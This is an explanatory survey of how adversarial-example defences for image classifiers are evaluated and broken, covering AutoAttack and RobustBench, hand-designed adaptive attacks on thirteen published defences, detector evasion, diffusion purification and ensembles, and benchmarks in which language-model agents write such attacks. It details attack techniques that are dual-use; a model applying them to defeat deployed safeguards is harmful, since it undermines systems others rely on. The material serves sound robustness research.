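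The random ensemble with 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an adaptive attack had both problems. Boytsov and colleagues add that AutoAttack's warning about randomised models is easy to miss. A model can also be random by accident, for example if someone leaves it in training mode with dropout (the random removal of internal values) on.

AutoAttack also does not adequately test detectors, because it tries to change the label but not to avoid rejection. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* objects that AutoAttack's changes are easy to detect, but this applies only to attackers who ignore the detector, as Carlini's attack on trapdoors showed.

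Defences that do extra computation at test time, such as Defense-GAN's search, can make backpropagation unreliable or extremely slow. AutoAttack cannot replace that computation with a smooth substitute. It has also overestimated the robustness of newer defences, including the multi-resolution *Ensemble everything everywhere*.

### What RobustBench accepts

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test, and Croce and colleagues excluded the kinds of model on which they didn't trust it:

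- models whose gradient with respect to the input is zero in general, for example because they round the input
- models that make random choices when classifying an image
- models that run an optimisation loop for each input

They argue that such defences, unless certified, often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They acknowledge that the exclusions could bias the ranking, and say they would drop the exclusions if a reliable standard test appeared. Because of these exclusions, a defence's absence from the list is not evidence that it fails.

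RobustBench requires a public paper and a copy of the trained model for each entry, and its organisers run the tests themselves. They can temporarily list a model without a copy, but they mark its score as unverified. The ranking also has a column for the lowest accuracy any evaluation has found, so an outsider with a better attack can correct an entry.

AutoAttack displays a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level left by the gradient attacks. This automates the check for whether a black-box attack beats a white-box one. In the 2021 version of the benchmark paper, k-WTA was the only entry with this warning. Running Square Attack 30 times instead of once lowered k-WTA's accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%, but Tramèr and colleagues lowered it to 0.16% with an attack designed for k-WTA.

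### How much a good score proves

For a deterministic network that meets RobustBench's conditions and triggers no warning, AutoAttack usually gives a fairly tight upper bound on robust accuracy. An additional attack lowered the scores of the top three CIFAR-10 entries in 2021 by at most 0.06 points. The score applies only to the norm and budget used in the test.

A good score is much weaker evidence for a new kind of defence, because its designers may have found something that stops only these four attacks. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini compares this to repairing a broken letter-substitution cipher by choosing a different substitution, which stops the previous attack but leaves the cipher just as weak. He notes that well over half of the 200 or more defence papers then online described defences that already resisted attackers limited to existing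 methods. Croce and Hein themselves recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test for new defences.

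## Designing an attack for one particular defence

Testing a new kind of defence requires an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. In the 2020 study that broke k-winners-take-all, Tramèr and colleagues built adaptive attacks for thirteen defences and described how they arrived at each one, including their failed attempts. Earlier papers had usually shown only the final attack, which gave other researchers little idea of how to design their own.

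### Thirteen defences

Tramèr and colleagues chose defences from papers accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences. When two defences shared an idea, they took only one, and they reported on every defence they selected. By their count, the share of defence papers with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But they found no explicit adaptive test in three of the thirteen papers they examined.

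Known techniques were enough to break all thirteen defences. The creators of twelve of them replied and confirmed the results. The table shows five of the defences on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm. "Before" is the accuracy under the attack used in each defence's own paper.

| Defence | How it works | Budget | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | Many networks each predict one bit of a code for the class | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
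| Ensemble diversity | Several networks learn to disagree about the wrong classes | 0.01 | 48% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | Averages the logits over blends of the image with other images | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image | 8/255 | 35% | 15% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Uses one adversarially trained detector per class | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

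Some robustness remains in the last three rows, but little of it comes from the new idea. The network inside mixup inference already had an accuracy of 42.5% without the blending. ME-Net is a partial exception, because its classifier kept about 10% accuracy even without the deletion and rebuilding step. Training on damaged pictures had apparently made it slightly robust. The ME-Net paper also combined the defence with adversarial training, but the new attack reduced that version's accuracy to 32%, less than the 40% or more that adversarial training alone gives the same network.

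### From reading the paper to a working attack

The procedure was much the same each time:

1. Read the paper, looking for reasons why the defence might fail and for results that seem odd.
2. Read the code, which may do something other than what the paper describes.
3. Work out which component stops the existing attacks.
4. Write the simplest loss that gradient descent could plausibly optimise.
5. Choose a method of optimising it, and run the attack.
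6. If the attack fails, find out why, and go back to step 3 or 4.

Sometimes an attack failed simply because it stopped too early. The ensemble-diversity paper reported more robustness than an adversarially trained network had, and its PGD attack did worse than a nearly identical attack without a random start. Both results suggested this problem, and the paper had used only ten steps. Making the steps three times larger cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 250 steps cut it to 10%, and three restarts to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues finished with an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. After they repeated it a few times, they had made the defence misclassify every image.

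An appendix to the mixup inference paper described an attack that averages the gradient over many random blends, but when Tramèr and colleagues read the code, they found that it ran PGD several times and averaged the finished images. Averaging several failed attacks is unlikely to produce a successful one. They instead ran PGD through the blending step itself, and 50 steps were enough to produce the result in the table.

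A complicated defence often depends mainly on one part. One of the thirteen, a generative classifier, scores each class by encoding the image with random noise, decoding it again and adding up four terms. Tramèr and colleagues compared the terms and found that only one differed much between classes. Attacking that term alone brought accuracy below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, before they had dealt with the detector attached to the classifier. They also found that the MNIST version's randomness made it misclassify 5–10% of unaltered images on any given try, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until it was misclassified.

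Tramèr and colleagues kept their attacks simple so that they could tell why one had failed. *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, another of the thirteen defences, shows the benefit. It accepts an image only if random noise barely changes the prediction and a gradient attack can change the label within a few steps. High-confidence adversarial examples tend to fail the second test, and examples close to the decision boundary tend to fail the first. The paper's own attack used a loss with four terms to try to satisfy both tests. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a high-confidence adversarial example with PGD, then used binary search along the straight line between it and the original image to find a point that passed both tests. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the defence detected none of the adversarial examples.

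### Consistent losses

An attack can fail because its loss is hard to optimise, as with saturated logits. Tramèr and colleagues found a more basic fault in several adaptive attacks, whose losses measured the wrong thing, so even a perfect optimiser might not have found an adversarial example. They call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack, so the input that maximises it is a successful attack whenever one exists.

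Even cross-entropy isn't quite consistent. Suppose an attacker can produce two altered versions of a cat picture. In the first, "cat" has a probability of 0.40 and the other nine classes have 0.067 each, so the label is still "cat" and the loss is 0.92. In the second, "cat" has 0.45 and "dog" has 0.55, so the label is wrong but the loss is only 0.80. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy will choose the first version, even though only the second fools the classifier. The logit margin avoids this because its sign changes exactly when the label goes from right to wrong.

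Asymmetrical adversarial training shows a more serious case. It trains a separate detector for each class, which should give high scores to real images of that class and low scores to altered images of other classes. The classifier answers with the highest-scoring class, and rejects the image if even that score is below a threshold. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected this defence to survive, since it was simple and its creators had tested it with an adaptive attack. That attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes:

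maxᵢ≠ᵧ hᵢ(x′)

where hᵢ is the score for class i and y is the true label. Suppose the scores for cat, dog and ship are 3, 1 and 0, and the picture shows a cat. If the attack raises the scores for both cat and dog by 3, its loss goes from 1 to 4, but the classifier still answers "cat".

Tramèr and colleagues picked a target class t and maximised

hₜ(x′) − maxᵢ≠ₜ hᵢ(x′)

With dog as the target, this difference is 1 − 3 = −2 before the change and 4 − 6 = −2 after it, so raising both scores by 3 brings the attack no closer to its goal. The difference becomes positive only when the classifier labels the image "dog". Once it exceeds a small margin, the attack switches to raising the dog score alone, to get above the rejection threshold. Running this attack for each of the nine wrong classes and keeping the best result reduced accuracy from 55% to 37% when the detector rejected 5% of normal images.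 Standard adversarial training achieves higher accuracy than that.

The same paper proposed a second version, in which an ordinary classifier chooses the label and only the detector for that label checks the image. Against this version, the original attack could use its budget to raise the score of a detector that the defence would never use. An attack that aimed at one class throughout cut accuracy from 30% to 11%.

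An attack with an inconsistent loss sometimes works anyway. The defence EMPIR takes a majority vote among three networks that store their numbers with different precision. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities. They knew this loss was inconsistent, because an attacker needs only two of the three votes, but they tried it first because it was simple. The attack reduced EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5%. If it had failed, though, that would have been poor evidence that EMPIR was robust.

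### Imitating a normal image: The Odds are Odd

*The Odds are Odd* is a detector that relies on how logits respond to noise. It takes the predicted class's lead over each other class, adds random noise to the image many times, and measures the average lead again. The score for class i is

(lead over i without noise) − (average lead over i with noise)

The defence rejects the image if this score is above a threshold for any class. Its creators expected noise to affect adversarial examples much more than normal images, and reported that the defence caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

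Invented numbers show why it catches standard attacks:

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal image | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| PGD example | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Carlini–Wagner example | 0.1 | −6 | 6.1 |

PGD keeps raising the loss, so the wrong label ends with an abnormally large lead, and noise destroys a good part of it. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops just across the decision boundary, where noise easily pushes the image back. The defence's creators had also tried PGD with EOT, which averages over the noise. That makes the wrong label survive the noise, but it doesn't keep the lead at a normal size.

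A successful adversarial example therefore needs an ordinary lead and ordinary resistance to noise. Tramèr and colleagues found a loss that asks for the first of these directly. They picked a normal image xₜ from another class and used PGD to minimise

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

where z is the full list of logits. If this distance reaches zero, the classifier gives x′ the label of xₜ with exactly the confidence that it has in a normal image.

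The attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the examples. Another version of the defence uses ten kinds of noise and needs thousands of noisy copies to classify one image. It caught fewer, 10%, because each of its tests has to be more lenient to avoid rejecting too many normal images. Tramèr and colleagues then applied EOT to the new loss, so that the logits also matched when the image was noisy. The detection rate fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector rejects normal images.

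The failed attack and the successful one both use EOT, but they average different losses. Another group independently published a very similar attack on this detector. Both results are for an ordinary classifier, and Tramèr and colleagues expect logit matching to work poorly against an adversarially trained one, because it is hard to make such a network produce another class's logits.

An attacker can match values deeper in the network in the same way. The CIFAR-10 version of the generative classifier first passes the image through a standard network, and everything else, including the detector, uses the features that this network extracts. Tramèr and colleagues first tried to attack the detector's own statistic, which was slow and didn't work. They then altered the image so that its features matched those of a normal image from another class, and this attack succeeded every time. It didn't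 need to target the detector's statistic separately, because the detector computes that statistic from the matched features.

### A step that changes nothing: error-correcting codes

Error-correcting codes let a receiver recover a message when some of its bits arrive wrong. The defence gives each class a code of this kind and trains one network per bit. Suppose cat is 000111, dog is 011001 and ship is 101010. Any two of these differ in four places. If the networks output 000101 for a cat picture, the closest code is still cat's, even though one network was wrong. An attacker should therefore have to fool several networks at once. Because each network learns a different task, the defence's creators also hoped that adversarial examples wouldn't carry over from one network to another.

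The paper reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every picture the same grey, so its attack must have failed. But the paper used the same plot to argue that the defence didn't mask its gradients, since accuracy fell quickly as the budget grew.

Tramèr and colleagues found a likely cause in the code. Each network ended with a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The code then took the logarithm of the result and passed it to a softmax, which exponentiates its inputs. The cross-entropy loss then took another logarithm.

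Mathematically, log(exp(y)) equals y, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But a computer evaluates the exponential and the logarithm separately. If y is 100, exp(y) is about 2.7 × 10⁴³, which is too large for a 32-bit number, so the computer stores infinity. Backpropagation then multiplies the slope of the exponential, which is now infinite, by the slope of the logarithm, which is 1/∞ = 0, and the product is undefined. If y is −110, exp(y) rounds to zero, so the slope of the exponential is zero, the slope of the logarithm is infinite, and the product is again undefined. The sigmoid already rounds to exactly 1 at an input of 20, which makes its computed slope zero.

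Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and the extra logarithm, which make the gradient unreliable without adding any robustness, and switched to the Carlini–Wagner loss. This brought accuracy below 20% at a budget of 0.031. They got it below 5% by running PGD five times against each of the nine wrong classes and keeping any adversarial example it passed through. With 100 steps per run, that is up to 4,500 gradient steps per image, far fewer than the two million needed to attack k-winners-take-all.

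### Ten earlier detectors

Many researchers turned to detecting adversarial examples because classifying them correctly had proved hard. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. By their strict standard, an attack had to make the detector no better than guessing, even if the detector rejected half of all normal images.

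Several of the detectors were extra networks trained to recognise adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner merged such a detector with the classifier into a single function that has one additional class, "adversarial". The ordinary classes keep their logits zᵢ, and the logit of the new class is

(D(x) + 1) · maxᵢ zᵢ(x)

where D(x) is positive if the detector would reject the image. Suppose the logits for dog, cat and ship are 4, 1 and 0. If D is 0.5, the new class gets 1.5 × 4 = 6 and wins. If D is −0.5, it gets 2, and "dog" wins. An attack that makes this function answer "dog" has fooled the classifier and the detector together. They could therefore use their existing attack without changes.

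The attack succeeded every time. Against one detector on MNIST, the average ℓ2 distance to an adversarial example rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. Against a detector on CIFAR-10 that examined the classifier's inner layers, it rose from 0.169 to 0.227, which is still too small a change to see.

The same trick failed on a detector that runs the network 30 times, switching off a random half of some internal values each time, and rejects images on which the predictions vary. This variation depends on the network's probabilities instead of its logits, and no setting of the constant c in the attack worked well. Carlini and Wagner dropped the merged function and instead searched for an image that many copies of the network, each with random values switched off, would all give the target label, since predictions that agree vary little. Although the detector made the attacker's task harder, this attack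 succeeded 98% of the time on MNIST, at an average distance of 3.68.

Some detectors relied on side effects of particular attacks. One used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mixture of standard patterns, and detected adversarial digits by their unusual use of the rarest patterns. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the black border around MNIST digits, where pixels are almost always zero in real images but existing attacks happened to change them. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border. Another detector, which measured how closely an image's features resemble those of the training data, also did well on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it rated 80% of the adversarial examples as more normal than the originals.

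### Combining weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues, in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether several detectors that each catch some attacks could together catch nearly all of them. They combined three of the ten detectors, rejecting any image that at least one flagged. To attack this combination, they extended the merged function by using the highest of the three detector scores as D. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 distance to an adversarial example rose from 0.11 without any detector to 0.18 with all three, but the perturbation was still invisible.

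One reason is that the detectors missed many of the same adversarial examples. Examples built to evade either of the two network-based detectors also evaded the one based on resemblance to the training data more than 90% of the time. Examples built to evade the resemblance-based detector evaded the network-based ones only about 20% of the time. Adding the weaker, resemblance-based detector to a stronger one therefore helped very little.

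He and colleagues also tested components designed to complement each other. Feature squeezing classifies the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a copy smoothed by a filter, and rejects the image if the three predictions differ too much. Reducing the colours should remove small changes to many pixels, and smoothing should remove large changes to a few. On MNIST, the adversarial examples that beat the combination were an average distance of 4.76 from the original images, compared with 3.86 for colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, the combination seemed weaker than colour reduction alone, at 0.60 compared with 0.95. The attack on colour reduction probably hadn't found the smallest changes that would work, since an image that beats the combination is usually still misclassified after its colours are reduced.

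These experiments used at most 100 images each and don't prove that every combination must fail. But the three ensembles in the 2020 study (error-correcting codes, ensemble diversity and EMPIR) did no better. A defender who combines methods needs evidence that attacking one part makes it harder to attack another.

### Can a program design the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated and that people must always design them by hand for each defence. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. AutoAttack's creators had tested it on four of them, and on two of those it only partly succeeded where the hand-made attack succeeded completely. Tramèr and colleagues also pointed out that for any attack, somebody can build a weak defence that happens to stop it.

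That last argument rules out relying on a fixed set of attacks. It doesn't rule out a program that studies the defence first and then puts together an attack to suit it. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, built a simple program of this kind, called A³. They broke published adaptive attacks down into reusable parts:

- attack algorithms and their settings, including restarts and EOT
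- loss functions, computed from logits or probabilities
- changes to the network, such as deleting a layer or applying BPDA to it

A³ first looks for layers to delete or replace. It then tries combinations of the other parts on a small sample of images and tests the most promising on larger samples. It clearly beat AutoAttack on ten of 24 defended models, finding adversarial examples for an extra 3.0% to 50.8% of images. On five adversarially trained models from RobustBench, it did no better than AutoAttack, as one would expect if their robustness is real.

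Comparisons with hand-made attacks are more informative. On one detector-based defence, AutoAttack left 77.6% accuracy, the best attack by the defence's own creators left 31.6%, and A³ left 26.9%. On *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, A³ left 3.1%, compared with 0% for the line search described earlier. On k-winners-take-all with adversarial training, it left 2.3%, compared with 0.16% for a hand-made attack, although Yao and colleagues had deliberately withheld the most suitable algorithm from the search. A³ came close to the experts on the last two defences, but it could only recombine parts that people had already invented, and Yao and colleagues thought that truly new attacks would still need experts.

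AI agents are less restricted, because they can read a defence's code and write their own code. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests how well language models do this without human help. Its simplified set has 24 published defences, rewritten for a self-study course to be as easy to analyse as possible. Its real set uses the code that researchers released with their papers.

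Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) described how they built the benchmark in an earlier version of the paper. They started from more than 600,000 papers and narrowed them down to 211 distinct defences with public code. Most of these would not run even after hours of work, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. The agent gets the defence's code, a working way to run it, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half of its clean accuracy.

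The agent works through four tasks in order, and can run code and read the results after each action:

1. Write a function that takes an image and returns the defence's class probabilities.
2. Make that function differentiable.
3. Run FGSM, to check that the gradient points somewhere useful.
4. Extend the attack to many steps.

The final results show a large gap between the two sets:

| Attacker | Simplified defences broken | Real defences broken |
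|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |

Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4 scored almost the same on the simplified defences, but Opus 4 broke more than twice the share of real ones. Results on exercises with tidy code are therefore a poor guide to how well a model handles research code.

The earlier version recorded where the agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model on the real set, completed the first task for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Half of its 40 failures came at the first task, before it had tried to compute a gradient. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that version doesn't have. Like the failures at the first task, these were programming problems more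 than failures to understand the defence.

The agents also made mistakes in designing attacks. For a step that had no derivative, the model once wrote a substitute gradient that added up the input pixels, which runs without errors but is useless to an attacker. When the gradient was obfuscated, the model never found the right repair. Giving the agents the defence's paper didn't help, and neither did giving them a published attack on the defence, probably because they usually got stuck too early to use either.

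A score of 37% doesn't mean that a better attacker could have broken the other 63%. Jung and Szyller's adversarially trained network, with 84% clean accuracy and 49% under attack, would count as unbroken because its robustness is real. However, some of the defences already had published attacks, which the models may have seen in training.

The scores are also a baseline from 2025. Opus 4 is several generations behind the models of late 2026, and models that program better should get past many of the early failures. Agents have since improved on human-designed attacks for a related problem, attacking language models. *Claudini* (2026) reports that they wrote algorithms that beat more than 30 existing ones, mostly by recombining them.

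The claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated was therefore too strong, though it still holds for any fixed tool. An evaluator can reasonably use an agent to search for a successful attack, since altered images that fool the defence are valid evidence against it, whoever produced them. If the agent finds nothing, the evaluator still has to check whether it missed a better attack, just as they would if a person's attack had failed.

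## Two recent kinds of defence under attack: generative cleaning and multi-resolution ensembles

Since 2022, papers have reported that two new kinds of defence match or beat adversarial training on standard benchmarks without training on adversarial examples. One is purification, which passes the input through a generative model before an ordinary classifier labels it, as PixelDefend and Defense-GAN did. The other feeds a network noisy copies of the picture at several resolutions and combines the predictions from its inner layers to choose a label. Both use randomness and computations that are hard to differentiate, so evaluators had to fix several problems at once.

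### Cleaning with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to clean images. Their defence, DiffPure, first adds a moderate amount of noise to the input x:

x′ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · n

Here n is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α sets how much of the original remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

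In the main CIFAR-10 tests, α was about 0.9, which gives the noise a standard deviation of about 0.32. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values from −1 to 1, so this is about 41/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, or five times the standard attack budget of 8/255. The noise should mask the adversarial change, and the model should then restore a natural picture.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and adversarial images closer together. They also proved an upper bound on how far the cleaned image can be from the original, and this bound rises with the amount of noise. With too much noise, the model may produce a natural-looking image of the wrong thing. In their tests, more noise steadily lowered clean accuracy, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell.

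Under AutoAttack, DiffPure kept 70.6% accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images. The best adversarially trained network of the same size that used no extra training data kept 65.2%. DiffPure also works against attacks measured in different norms. In a test with a smaller classifier, it kept 70.0% under the usual ℓ∞ budget and 70.9% under an ℓ2 budget of 1. A network trained against ℓ∞ changes kept 49.0% and 19.2%, respectively.

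When they removed the randomness from the denoising steps, accuracy under attack dropped to 39.9%. They concluded that randomness makes the defence more robust, but the same drop would occur if the randomness had only been weakening the attack.

### Getting a gradient through the cleaning

A white-box attacker has to backpropagate through every denoising step, and each step is a full run of a large network. Backpropagation normally stores the intermediate values from all of these runs. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit at most 20 steps into 40 GB of memory, too few for the full process. According to *DiffAttack* (2023), the attack is also harder because the gradient can vanish or explode over so many steps and the defence draws new noise each time.

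Researchers have tried four ways around the memory problem. BPDA with the identity needs the least computation. It worked well against PixelDefend but works badly against diffusion models. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes this to how much the defence changes a clean image. Blurring and JPEG compression leave a clean image almost unchanged, so a slope of 1 is a reasonable guess for them, but a diffusion model makes large, structured changes.

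Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation instead of storing intermediate values. In theory the gradient is exact, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim instead used ordinary backpropagation through a surrogate process, which fits in memory because it removes the same total amount of noise in fewer steps.

The fourth method, checkpointing, gives the exact gradient. The attacker saves only the image after each step and the noise drawn there, which for a CIFAR-10 image is a few thousand numbers per step. Then, working backward from the last step, the attacker reruns one step at a time from its saved image, computes that step's gradient, multiplies it into the running product and discards the intermediate values. Every step therefore runs twice.

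### What the better gradients found

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, used checkpointing with APGD, averaging 20 draws of the noise at each step. The table compares their results with earlier ones for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all with the same type of classifier:

| Evaluation | Attack | Gradient | Accuracy left |
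|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | BPDA | Identity | 81.5% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD | Adjoint | 74.4% |
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack | Surrogate | 63.6% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD | Surrogate | 46.8% |
| Du and colleagues | APGD | Exact | 45.7% |

Most of the drop came from replacing the adjoint method with direct backpropagation, even when the backpropagation went through an approximate process. With surrogate gradients, accuracy was 17 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws per step. *ADBM* (2024) reported a similar figure, 45.8%, for a version of DiffPure with a larger classifier, so three evaluations with different code agree fairly closely.

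Some related defences did far worse. Guided purification pulls the cleaned image back towards the input to preserve its content. The best-known version had 75.6% accuracy under BPDA, but Lee and Kim lowered this to 24.1%. Removing the guidance raised accuracy to 38.4%, apparently because the guidance also preserves the adversarial change. Du and colleagues also attacked a purifier based on an energy-based model, a network that scores how natural an image is, and reduced its accuracy to 7.8%.

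Purification doesn't seem to add robustness to a classifier that already has some. Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure and adversarial training worked better together than separately, but Lee and Kim found the opposite when they used only five denoising steps in both the defence and the attack. Putting purification in front of an adversarially trained classifier lowered its robust accuracy from 69.0% to 58.2%, and to 53.0% with more noise.

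Lee and Kim also proposed a defence that purifies the image eight times and adds more noise in the later rounds. Its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 55.8%, compared with 66.0% for adversarial training with the same type of classifier. On ImageNet at 4/255 it did slightly better than adversarial training, 42.2% to 39.1%, but they used only 20 PGD steps in that test.

A newer record, set by *NADD* (Nguyen and Ta, 2026), has the same weakness. *NADD* adds more noise both before and during denoising, and reports 44.2% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, about two points above the previous best. Nguyen and Ta tested on only 512 images, which gives a standard error of about 2.2 points, roughly the size of the gain. They also used approximate gradients where they couldn't compute full ones, and AutoAttack was the weaker attack in Lee and Kim's comparison.

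### How many times to purify

A randomised defence can label the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Most evaluations purify each finished adversarial example only once and record the result. If an example fools the classifier in 20% of purifications, a single test will usually record a failed attack, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once.

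Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, therefore argued that single tests understate the risk. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, agreed and counted an image as broken if any of several purifications led to a wrong label. By this measure, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. This figure isn't comparable with those in the table above, because repeated attempts also catch mistakes that the attack didn't cause. In the tests by Du and colleagues, averaging the outputs of 50 purifications raised clean accuracy from 89.0% to 93.3%, so some unaltered images must be misclassified only on some runs. A fair comparison would measure clean accuracy by the same worst-case rule.

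The defender can also repeat purification and combine the results. In the same tests, averaging over 50 purifications lowered accuracy under attack from 45.7% to 42.8%. Kassis and colleagues found that a majority vote over many purified copies kept partial robustness against attacks with a norm budget. They then defeated the vote with smooth changes spread over many neighbouring pixels, which survive the added noise better than pixel-level changes. They contrast this attack with norm-bounded ones, so it weakens the practical case for purification but doesn't refute a claim of robustness within a budget of 8/255.

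The two groups disagree about how to average gradients. Wang and colleagues hold that averaging over all purifications can mislead the attack, so they concentrate on the vulnerable purifications. Kassis and colleagues found that such refinements made attacks weaker than plain averaging with correct gradients. They use up to 128 draws per step. They also report faults in all the earlier checkpointing code they examined. In some of it, rounding made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Other code ignored the gradient that flows through the guidance.

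They also dispute the main theoretical argument for purification, that its output must lie close to the distribution of natural images. That is true only if the denoising network is accurate on every input. Like any other network, it makes errors, and an attacker who backpropagates through it can exploit them to make it produce images that the classifier gets wrong.

Diffusion purification appears to have some robustness on CIFAR-10 when attacked with exact gradients, but DiffPure's robust accuracy is at most about 43–46%. This is well below what adversarial training achieves, and diffusion purification takes far longer to label an image.

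### Compression that invents detail

Image compression can clean an image with less computation. Compressing and decompressing an image discards fine detail, which may include adversarial changes. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked several neural networks trained to compress images, each placed in front of an ImageNet classifier.

One of them, Hyperprior, masked its gradients almost completely. These are the results at 4/255, where accuracy without an attack was 78.7%:

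| Attack on Hyperprior | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| PGD with the true gradient | 78.8% |
| PGD on the classifier alone, ignoring the compression | 48.8% |
| BPDA with the identity | 10.9% |
| BPDA with a network trained to imitate the compressor | 1.0% |

An attack that ignored the defence did much better than one with full access to it, which is a clear sign of gradient masking. When Räber and colleagues also replaced the compressor's gradient with random numbers, PGD did about as badly as before.

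Compressors were harder to attack when they produced realistic images, meaning ones that look like natural photographs even where they differ from the originals. Such a compressor may discard the texture of a tree's leaves and invent a plausible replacement. The compressor CRDR has an adjustable realism setting, which allowed a direct comparison. Several adaptive attacks, using ten PGD steps at 4/255, left 34.5% accuracy at high realism and 16.3% at low realism.

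Ten steps weren't enough, though. They ran longer attacks on 5,000 images:

| PGD steps, 4/255 | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% |

The high-realism version starts with higher clean accuracy and keeps a larger share of it after 400 steps (31%, compared with 17%), so realism seems to make the attacker's task harder.

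Räber and colleagues go further and argue that the remaining accuracy is genuine, because PGD reduces it almost to zero at 16/255. But a partly masked model can pass that test, which shows only that the gradient is useful at large budgets. Their own plots give some reason for doubt, since the loss surface varied about six times as much with CRDR as without it, at either realism setting. At 16/255, BPDA with an imitation network sometimes beat the true gradient. The 19.2% is best read as an upper bound on robust accuracy that a more specialised attack could lower. Adding CRDR to eleven leading RobustBench models reduced the robust accuracy of every one, much as purification did in Lee and Kim's tests.

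Simple transformations have also performed poorly in newer settings. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested them on 60 web-shop pages shown to AI agents as images. Against an attacker who didn't know about the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. An adaptive attack reduced these figures to 8.3% and 12.1%.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

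The second kind of defence comes from *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024). It was inspired by human eyes, which constantly make small movements and see an object at many levels of blur. For CIFAR-10, the defence makes four copies of each picture, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side. It adds random noise to each copy, enlarges them to the same size and adds noise again. It also shifts the copies by up to three pixels and slightly changes their contrast and colour. A single network receives all four as one input with 12 colour channels instead of three.

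The defence then combines predictions from inside the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a small classifier on the output of each layer and found that an attack on the final layer hardly affects the earlier ones. If an attack makes the network label a dog as a car, the classifiers on most of its layers still label it a dog.

Averaging the layers' logits would let one badly fooled layer decide the result. Their voting rule, CrossMax, is meant to prevent this:

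1. Subtract each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits.
2. Subtract each class's highest remaining score, taken across the layers, from all of that class's scores.
3. Give each class its third-highest score across the layers, and choose the class with the highest result.

Suppose three layers give cat a logit of 3 and dog a logit of 1, while a fooled fourth layer gives cat 0 and dog 20. The averages are 2.25 for cat and 5.75 for dog, so dog wins. Under CrossMax, step 1 leaves the first three layers with 0 for cat and −2 for dog, and the fourth with −20 for cat and 0 for dog. Step 2 changes nothing here, because the highest score for each class is already 0. The third-highest scores are 0 for cat and −2 for dog, so cat wins.

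The same example shows how CrossMax can obstruct a gradient. Raising the fourth layer's dog logit from 20 to 21 doesn't change the result, so the gradient through that layer is zero. Each class's score depends on only a few layers at a time, and which layers these are can change as the attack progresses. Fort and Lakshminarayanan wanted this switching to make attacks harder.

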